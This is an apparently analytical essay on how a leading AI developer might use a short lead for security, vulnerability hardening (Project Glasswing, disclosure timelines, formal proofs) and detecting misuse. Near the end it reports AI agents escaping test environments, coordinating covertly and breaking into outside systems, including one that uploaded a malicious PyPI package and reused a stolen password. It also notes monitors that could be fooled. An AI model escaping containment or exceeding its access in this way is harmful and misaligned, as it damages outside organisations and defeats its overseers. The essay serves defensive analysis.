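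Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, may have helped too. Both Anthropic and the White House have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House maintained that the copies match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking ability of the earlier GLM-5.1 as an example. If Lebovic is right, a leader that sells access to its best model is also helping to train the models that will compete with its next ones.

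### Protecting a lead

Magma can do more about theft than about anything else that erodes its lead. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), AI safety researcher Josh Clymer's plan for a company he also calls Magma, recommends concentrating security on the model weights. Weights are easier to protect than research ideas, because a spy can get an idea out of an employee in conversation but cannot get the weights that way. Once AI can do research, the weights are also more valuable than the ideas, since whoever steals them can use the model to produce new ideas on demand.

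Eventually the weights may need protection against the most capable states. Clymer wants work to begin early on measures that take years to develop, such as security features built into AI chips and checks on the hardware supply chain. He also hopes that AI could monitor every log file and every employee action, though this would fail if an attacker could fool the monitor or if the monitor were misaligned. Experts told him that preparing such security requires working closely with government agencies, which have years of experience breaking into companies and know methods they have never published.

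Companies may not get political support for the strictest measures until less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous. Clymer therefore also wants research on how to add strong security quickly. One proposal is hardware that limits how much data can leave a computing cluster. Suppose Magma runs its best model only in a cluster that lets out 2 gigabytes a day. The model's written answers would fit within the limit, but a thief would need 500 days to copy weights of 1,000 gigabytes. The limit would not stop an employee from telling a rival how Magma trained the model.

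Magma's lead also depends on other companies' security. If Magma is seven months ahead of a thief who then steals the weights of a company two months behind Magma, Magma's lead over the thief falls to two months. Clymer therefore favours security measures that other developers can also adopt.

Restricting who may use a model also protects the lead, because it keeps the model from most attackers and leaves imitators with fewer outputs to train on. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Glasswing's members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It provided $100 million in credits so that they could repair their software before Mythos Preview, or a model like it, became widely available. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time, as Fasano and colleagues reported.

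Z.ai gave its selected security partners a much shorter head start of two weeks before it released GLM-5.3's weights to everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai defended its choice by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them.

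The complaint is partly fair, since Glasswing first protected the organisations that Anthropic selected. But a small security team gains little from an open release if attackers get the same tool on the same day. A company can add small teams to a restricted programme at any time, but it cannot take back weights once people have downloaded them. Z.ai's argument is therefore a better case for vetting more defenders faster than for publishing the weights.

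Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a months-long lead by keeping the model away from attackers. That lead ended when Z.ai trained a comparable model, GLM-5.3. No access policy at Anthropic could have prevented this.

### Clymer's plan for spending the lead

Clymer's Magma is in a weaker position than Karnofsky's. It is within a few months of the frontier but not necessarily in front. He assumes that AI could automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year. Magma's only aim is to reduce the risk that AI systems, or people using them, take power from democratic governments. He considers three outcomes:

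- Magma makes its own researchers obsolete. It builds AI that can carry on AI development at least as capably and trustworthily as its staff, and hands the work over. Magma doesn't need to make superhuman AI safe by itself, because it can leave that to the AI researcher.
- The leading developers agree to a long pause, of perhaps four months or more. Clymer prefers this outcome wherever it is achievable.
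- Magma "self-destructs", meaning that it slows down alone and lets others overtake it. This frees staff and computing power for safety work, and the sacrifice makes its warnings more believable.

On the way to any of these, Magma adjusts three kinds of "knobs". The velocity knob divides its effort between more capable AI and safety. The preparation knob divides the safety effort between future risks and the risks of today's systems. The portfolio knobs divide the safety effort by type of work: keeping dangerous AI from spreading, giving other developers safety methods, persuading people to use those methods, and defending the world against AI that lacks them.

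His advice changes once AI makes AI software research about three times as fast as it was in 2024. He calls that number fairly arbitrary, and thinks overall AI progress would speed up less, perhaps 1.5 times. Before that point, he advises Magma to build more capable AI at close to full speed, letting safety work slow it by no more than about 5%. Most of the safety effort should go into preparation, especially raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and developing extreme security.

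In the lead model, this looks like a poor choice. If Magma gave up 5% of its pace and erosion were 0.25, it would complete only 1.2 months of protective work before a seven-month lead ran out. Clymer favors waiting because he expects each month of safety work to achieve more later. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast, eight months of it will produce more than six years of ordinary progress. He thinks Magma would waste much of this help unless its human researchers had prepared reliable logs of what AI agents do, tools for overseeing the agents' work and good ways of judging whether a safety method succeeds.

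Suppose Magma follows his advice for a year, which leaves it 3.4 months ahead, and then stops advancing and puts everything into protection. The lead lasts another 2.7 months. If AI now makes protective work ten times as fast, Magma gets 27 months' worth done, compared with the 5.6 months' worth it would have done by stopping a year earlier. But if rivals' research is also ten times as fast, the remaining lead closes in about eight days and Magma completes only 2.7 months' worth. The plan works if Magma can use AI to speed up protective work well before its rivals can use it to speed up their research. A developer that is only in the leading pack can't count on having AI that useful so far ahead of its rivals.

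Clymer admits that his plan, which allows a safety-minded company to race, "sure sounds reckless". He argues that moving fast does little harm early on, because AI that hasn't yet sped up research this much is probably too weak to pose a significant extreme risk, and because other companies probably wouldn't slow down if Magma did, given how little political will there is to coordinate. Speed also gives Magma better AI to work with, more persuasive demonstrations of danger, more money and more influence. He expects this balance to shift later, so that slowing down substantially will be right at some point.

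The reply is stronger for one company than for several. Each cautious developer can reason that the others won't slow down. If they all follow the plan, they reach the dangerous period sooner, and governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare. Clymer lists competitive pressure among the downsides of speed but judges it small at this stage. The plan also relies on the company to slow down at the right time. By then it will have spent years hiring, raising money and making promises to investors on the basis of speed, and it will have to identify the threshold while its staff are excited about how much the AI is helping them.

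What Magma should do after the threshold depends on its competitors. If a coordinated pause is plausible, Clymer would always choose it. Otherwise, he thinks a company that is unlikely to fall decisively behind should aim to automate its research safely, since it can still give up its position later. A company that is likely to fall behind should put heavy resources into safety and warnings while it still has influence. If it is six months behind when the leader fully automates AI development, it may have only a few months left in which its actions matter. He holds these last two rules weakly.

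Clymer expects the defensive use of AI to need less preparation than other safety work. The most dangerous systems will require defenders of similar ability, and he thinks such defenders could mostly work out what to do themselves. He suggests that Magma prepare by winning customers in high-stakes settings such as government and the military. Experience with software gives some reason to start earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A published fix can help attackers until it reaches users, and delivering it quickly depends on arrangements between organisations that even a clever AI would need time to set up.

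### How much difference the effort makes

Two forecasters who worked through Karnofsky's scenario put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects) at 25% and 56%. They thought a few months of full-time study might move their estimates to somewhere within 10–50% and 42–78%, respectively. The more pessimistic forecaster thought attack would probably have the advantage over defence. Magma might extend a period of low risk by up to a few years, but probably not by many. Even that could allow thousands or millions of person-years of safety research if AI did the work.

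Both forecasters thought that changing the amount of effort would make very little difference. They asked what would happen if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared, because they found this easier to imagine than a doubling. The pessimist expected the chance of success to fall by 3%, from 25% to about 24.3%, and the other forecaster expected it to fall by 0.4%, from 56% to 55.8%. The pessimist's main reason was that success depends mostly on how hard it is to align AI, which nobody controls.

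These figures concern the whole field's workforce. The more optimistic forecaster's own reasoning suggests that how Magma uses its lead also matters a good deal. The forecaster gave Magma a 50% chance of having advanced, useful AI assistants. If AI turned out misaligned by default, Magma would have a 50–90% chance of correcting the problem with such assistants and a 10% chance without them. If we take the middle of each range, including a 10–60% chance that AI is aligned by default, raising the chance of having good assistants from 50% to 60% would add about four percentage points to Magma's chance of success. That is nearly 20 times the loss the same forecaster expected if half the field disappeared. The inputs are guesses, but they support Clymer's view that preparing to use AI for safety research should be one of the main priorities within Magma's safety effort.

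## Finding and fixing weaknesses before others can exploit them

A head start of four to seven months helps defenders only if they use it to remove weaknesses. The case for doing so assumes that AI systems of similar ability will find many of the same flaws. If Magma's trusted AI searches a hospital's software first and the hospital repairs what it finds, an equally capable hostile AI that arrives later will find fewer ways in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of its programme for defenders, similarly argues that the abilities that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it valuable for finding and fixing flaws.

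The benefit depends on how much the two systems' findings overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that the software has 1,000 flaws and each system can find 800 of them. If both find the same 800 and the hospital has repaired them all, the hostile system finds nothing. If the two sets of findings are independent, the hostile system can find 80% of the 200 flaws that remain, or 160. The hospital has removed most of the flaws, but an intruder may need only one. If repairs were slow and the hospital had fixed only half of the 800, the hostile system would find 400 flaws even with complete overlap.

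### From discovery to installation

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws far more than the work that follows. Suppose an AI model examines a free code library that reads medical scans and reports that a malformed scan might let an attacker run code on a hospital's computer. Anthropic calls each distinct crash or suspected flaw a candidate until someone has checked it. Security researchers then triage the candidate by reproducing the problem, judging how serious it is, looking for an existing fix and writing a report. They then disclose the flaw privately to the people who maintain the library, who are often volunteers.

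The maintainers write and release a patch. To give them a reason to hurry, the finder sets a date after which it will publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. The software industry's convention is 90 days. If the maintainers release a patch sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after the release so that users have time to install it.

The maintainers have little control over installation. The company that makes the hospital's scanner software has to build the new version of the library into its product and test it, and the hospital has to find a time to take its scanners out of use. Until the scanners are updated, the hospital is no safer than before, and the published patch may even help attackers.

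### Project Glasswing's first results

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to harden software in this way. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations whose code many others rely on, because one repair in Windows or Linux can protect everybody who installs it. These organisations were to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and the open-source code they use, and to test their networks by attacking them. Anthropic provided credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations to support maintainers. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

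One of the model's early finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched these flaws by the time Anthropic announced them.

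Anthropic published fuller results on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them serious (high or critical severity). Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as serious ones. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

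Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting for Anthropic to report them. The number of patches was low partly because most of the reports were well inside the 90-day window, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches that maintainers released without a security notice. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was also low because maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but the true average is probably longer because the slowest repairs weren't finished yet and so weren't counted.

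Organisations that searched their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release.

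The contrast probably depends more on who repairs the flaw than on which model finds it. Anthropic also sells a scanning tool, Claude Security, which then ran on the less capable Claude Opus 4.7. Businesses used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They owned the code and employed people to maintain it, whereas a flaw in open-source code usually goes unfixed until a volunteer repairs it. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, which have an interest in a good result, and the 2,100 may include many minor flaws.

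### The dispute over how many flaws maintainers have fixed

By November the backlog had grown. The table gives the totals for open-source software, including minor flaws. The May totals for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which relayed the dashboard's figures to a security mailing list. The November totals come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

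| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. Some of those reports are wrong and will need no patch.

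VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports far fewer fixes. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, counted 217 among the 37,966 findings and thought this looked like "a staggering failure".

The figures 217 and 629 both come from Anthropic's update of 2 November. The 629 is Anthropic's total for reported flaws that it knows maintainers have patched. Garrity's 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lags behind that total because it lists findings one by one and names the affected project only after the disclosure window closes.

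The lag also explains why progress looked so slow to Garrity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that in September the ledger had 202 fixes and the total was 421. Over the next two months, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the total gained 208. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger carefully. Anthropic is certainly behind in publishing, since it acknowledged in November that some serious flaws had passed their 90-day deadline unpublished.

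VulnCheck's own records suggest that the count of 217 fixes is too low, because it has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic. An entry doesn't prove that a patch exists, but if the ledger were complete, it would be surprising to see twice as many entries as fixes. Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings also exaggerates the failure, because most of the findings are possible flaws that nobody has checked or reported, and maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about.

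The count of 629 patched flaws is also incomplete. Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release quietly, and the total excludes flaws that partners such as Mozilla found and fixed in their own code. It also counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release the patch, even if no hospital has installed it. For hardening, what matters most is the number of repairs installed, which neither 217 nor 629 measures.

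Garrity's criticisms of quality are stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of its reports by early November. He rejected 19 and rated six as minor. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure is a poor guide to what maintainers will find worth fixing because it includes real flaws they will choose not to fix. Curl may be an unusually hard case because so many people have already searched its code.

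VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. The flaws may never have been very dangerous, but successful hardening would produce the same result, since attackers have less use for a flaw that has already been fixed. Both companies have a commercial interest here. Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws, and VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are likely to use, which its customers need less if AI can find and fix everything.

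The two companies agree that human review is the bottleneck. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates but had reviewed only about 6,000. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 by November. Even if they did all of that work in the seven months after Glasswing's launch, they reviewed about 900 a month, and at that rate the remaining 31,600 would take them almost three more years. They don't need to review every minor flaw, but clearing the whole backlog would take several times as long as the lead lasts.

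OSS Scanner moves the review to maintainers, who were already short of time. Anthropic has also put $35 million of credits into a Defender Advantage Fund. The Next Web (2026) reported that the fund's grants will pay for patching widely used projects, automating the work so that others can copy it, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. A newer version of Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5, suggests a fix for each flaw, but SecurityWeek noted that a person must approve the fix before anyone deploys it. Approval takes time, but removing that step would be rash given how Mythos 5 behaved in AISI's July exercise.

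### Rediscovery and shorter deadlines

While a report waits for review, someone else may find the same flaw, which security researchers call rediscovery. In September Garrity identified 18 flaws listed in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, the company AISLE also found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. The ledger's "duplicates", which rose from two to 1,670 between September and November, don't show that anybody else found the same flaws. VulnCheck treated them as evidence of rediscovery, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings.

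Different parties sometimes find the same flaw independently, which supports the assumption that capable systems tend to find the same flaws. A repair is therefore more likely to remove something an attacker would have used, but each week of delay is also more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance each month of finding any given flaw. Among 1,000 unpatched flaws, the attacker would find about 143 in 90 days and 50 in 30 days.

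Anthropic responded on 16 November with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which cuts the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. The company explained that the old window was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, which it no longer believes. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, down from 45.

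The effect is large relative to a seven-month lead, or about 210 days. Suppose triage takes 30 days, maintainers use the whole disclosure window to write a patch, and users need another 60 days to install it. Under the old window, a flaw found on day 30 reaches maintainers on day 60 and has a patch on day 150, which users finish installing on day 210, when the lead ends. The table gives the latest day on which Magma could find a flaw and still have users install the patch by the end of the lead. Its last row assumes that maintainers write the patch in two weeks, the average from May.

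| Time maintainers take to patch | Seven-month lead | Four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Day 30 | Already too late at the start |
| 30 days | Day 90 | The first day |
| 14 days | Day 106 | Day 16 |

With a seven-month lead, the 30-day window gives Magma three months of useful searching instead of one. With a four-month lead, at the low end of what recent open-weight models suggest, even the new window leaves almost no time. These figures depend on how long installation takes, which no disclosure policy controls. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Poireault's magazine, Infosecurity. If installation alone took three months, a flaw found on the first day of a seven-month lead would barely be fixed in time under the old window.

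A shorter deadline helps if it makes maintainers work faster, but if they can't, Anthropic will publish flaws that nobody has fixed. Many reports have no known patch, so this could happen often. To reduce the risk, Anthropic plans to include a patch with its reports where possible and agree on a manageable pace with each project. It will also negotiate longer deadlines for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

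The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Almost two-thirds of the reports Anthropic had sent by November had no outside check, so if future reports are similar, the change may affect only a minority of them. The exemption is reasonable while so many unchecked reports are wrong, but it means that triage will limit the speed of repair more than the deadlines do.

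### Proving that flaws are absent

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas finding flaws one at a time doesn't show defenders how many remain. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must always or never do, and then a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it. A separate program checks every step of the proof. This used to take experts years, so few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with a company called Theorem.

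Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. Such testing can miss a flaw for years. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had never triggered, even though they had run the faulty line of code five million times.

A proof covers every input within its limits, including ones no test has tried. The companies converted existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude proved that the compiled program would finish normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software, and that the proofs cover 239 of the points where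 its tests enter the code.

According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs to verify existing software. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and it prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured documents.

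Proofs also make it harder for a misaligned AI to hide a flaw it knows about. If the specification rules out that kind of flaw, the proof checker would reject a proof that ignored it. Magma could therefore use an AI it does not fully trust to write the proofs, as long as the checker works and people Magma trusts write or check the specifications.

However, the guarantee covers only the functions that the chosen tests reach, in a model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip. Most servers and phones use other kinds of chip. A program can also be insecure without crashing. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that would let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to recognise a bank's website. The library would accept the forgery and keep running normally, so a proof that it never crashes would not rule out the flaw. Ruling it out would require specifying exactly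 which certificates the library should accept.

Tolmach and Klaus likewise argued in *The proof is in the spec* (2026), about an earlier use of Claude to check software, that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and modelling the software accurately. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells that expertise, but the wolfSSL flaw supports their argument. The 123 libraries are better protected against one common type of attack, and the method could cover more if people can write good specifications quickly enough.

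### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives defenders access to its security models and tools. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering vetted members GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had found leading models refusing their requests, because a request to test a network can look like a request to attack it. A few days earlier OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, over its hacking ability.

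When OpenAI tested how well Astra could attack the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the maintainers. Comparing the Daybreak programme with Glasswing would require OpenAI to publish how many repairs Daybreak's members have made.

SC Media noted that Google introduced Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding flaws, in 2024, two years before Glasswing. Google is also a Glasswing partner. Its older OSS-Fuzz project supplied Anthropic with the tests behind the 123 proofs, and Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on it. Such shared tools can remain useful after any one company loses its lead, because defenders can keep running the tests with whatever model is best at the time.

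### A hardened network that did not hold

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a result that looks bad for hardening, from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It follows many recommended defensive practices and, unlike earlier networks, has no weakness planted for the attacker to find.

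GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hardest cyber test in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its simulated networks before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

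The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models ran without the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours and cut off the intruder's access. But many companies have no one watching their networks at night, and a thief who copied a model's weights could also remove its safeguards.

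AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the top level on its scale for hacking ability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is more reassuring about the older of the two models. It reports that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular's targets did not have Zero Energy's setup error, and the two findings may simply reflect different standards of hardening. If so, stronger defences can still stop a model that gets past good ordinary security practice, at least for now.

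Zero Energy did not test the hardening argument directly, because people designed its defences and nobody had first let a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra spend weeks attacking the network while engineers closed each route it found. AISI could run that experiment by having one model harden the network and then measuring how often an equally capable model still gets in. If the attacker's success rate barely fell, that would be strong evidence against the argument, because it would suggest that the weaknesses the two models find overlap too little for hardening to protect the network.

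The low cost of the attack also helps defenders. At $168 a run, a company could attack its own network every week for less than $9,000 a year, plus its engineers' time. Many of the weaknesses in a company network are faulty settings or excessive permissions, which the company can correct itself without waiting for a maintainer or a disclosure window. A hospital with no security staff would still struggle to act on the results, and attackers who got a comparable model before it fixed the weaknesses could find them at the same cost.

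### Hardening beyond software

There is much less evidence for hardening outside software, though the same approach could in principle help people resist fraud and manipulation. Anthropic reported that at one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made phone calls posing as someone else. This is a single case, and requiring staff to call customers back on a known number might have worked as well. A misaligned AI that tried to persuade officials or voters would be harder to stop, because there is often no agreed way to tell manipulation from legitimate argument.

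The installation problem is worse in biological defence. Once a maintainer has written a software patch, it can be copied for almost nothing, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and cleaner indoor air needs equipment in every building. A trusted AI might greatly speed up the design of a vaccine or an air filter, but in software, speeding up the first step has mostly moved the backlog to the people who do the later ones. Magma could probably best use a seven-month lead against an engineered pathogen by improving existing defences, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, where it could work with a small number of suppliers instead of every hospital and household.

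## Detecting dangerous AI systems and misuse elsewhere

Magma cannot repair every hospital's software before attackers get comparable AI, so it also needs to know who is using dangerous AI and how. A company can do much of this detection without a treaty or inspection rights, using its own records, the public internet, and models that anyone can buy or download. The table lists four targets.

| Target | Data Magma has | What its AI looks for | Who can act | What stays hidden |
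|---|---|---|---|---|
| People misusing Magma's models | Conversations, account and payment details, network addresses | Attack planning, dangerous biology, networks of fake accounts | Magma, which can ban users and warn victims, other companies and governments | Work done with other models, and conversations Magma has agreed not to keep |
| Magma's own agents exceeding their task | Records of their reasoning and actions | Escape attempts, unexpected internet access, attacks on outsiders | Magma, which can stop the agent | Runs that nobody monitors |
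| Rogue agents on the internet | Public web pages and decoy servers | Messages between agents, and visitors that respond as language models do | Website owners, hosting companies and whoever runs the agent | Private channels, and often the operator |
| Dangerous properties of other developers' released models | The models themselves | Dangerous skills, deception, weak safeguards | The developer, its customers and governments | Unreleased models, and faults the tests don't trigger |

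### People misusing the company's own models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biology. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common misuse is or how much of it the company misses.

One investigation began in May 2026, when an automated classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily, and planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI labs and governments. The operator regained access within days and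 changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

Other kinds of fraud can be found only by comparing many accounts. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed that the users thought they were talking to humans.

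Stolen credentials make that comparison harder. A French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The month-long campaign used only stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, so the hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners.

Anthropic can sometimes intervene before an operation does much damage, because people use Claude to prepare it. When Anthropic removed a French advertising agency's account, the agency had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but few real readers had responded. Once such material leaves Claude, Anthropic depends on outside researchers to track it. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

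Outsiders can check some of the claims in Anthropic's report. Microsoft had separately described the method that Russian hackers in one of Anthropic's cases used to attack hotel guests through the WiFi, and Anthropic published web addresses and other technical traces that defenders can look for. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified", which is true of much of the report because outsiders cannot read the conversations.

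### Privacy and private intelligence

To detect misuse, a company must examine its customers' conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. Many businesses therefore pay for zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep the content of their requests. The platform behind the chikungunya case used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic now argues that to provide safe access to its models' most advanced biological abilities, it must retain some data and check who its users are and where they work.

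One compromise is to allow zero retention for most work and require retention for the few models or abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Software can search the retained conversations first, so that people read only the ones it flags. A hospital could then keep its billing questions private but would have to accept some monitoring if it wanted help with dangerous viruses.

Retaining data is of little use if nobody looks at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled the misuse filters for about 50,000 contractors giving feedback on Claude. The same setting stopped the system from recording alarms, so Anthropic could later find suspicious conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

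A harder objection is that this work turns an AI company into a private intelligence service. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also saw material from people who had never chosen to use Claude, because, according to Anthropic, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Those requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database and footage from hundreds of cameras that somebody was using to track one person in Chengdu.

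Anthropic replies that AI companies can see threats that governments cannot, and that early warning gives governments time to act. This is a good argument for searching for grave harms named on a short, published list, because the company already holds the data and may be the only party able to notice them. It is a weaker argument for surveying a country's research in general. A company could mistake a vaccine project for a weapons project and report the scientists to a government, and the scientists might never learn why they had lost their funding or been arrested. Magma could reduce this danger by recording every disclosure it makes to a government and letting an outside body audit the records.

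### The company's own agents

Magma has the best data about its own agents because it can record everything they write and do, but it also has to read the records. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack.

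OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own models. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic encouraged other AI labs to do similar reviews.

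That search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

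All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, which had left internet access open by mistake. Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the fourth took place in January. Anthropic therefore took about seven months to discover it, which is as long as the whole lead in the earlier examples.

Outsiders reacted much faster to one of the other incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic learned of its model's role only when it searched the transcripts.

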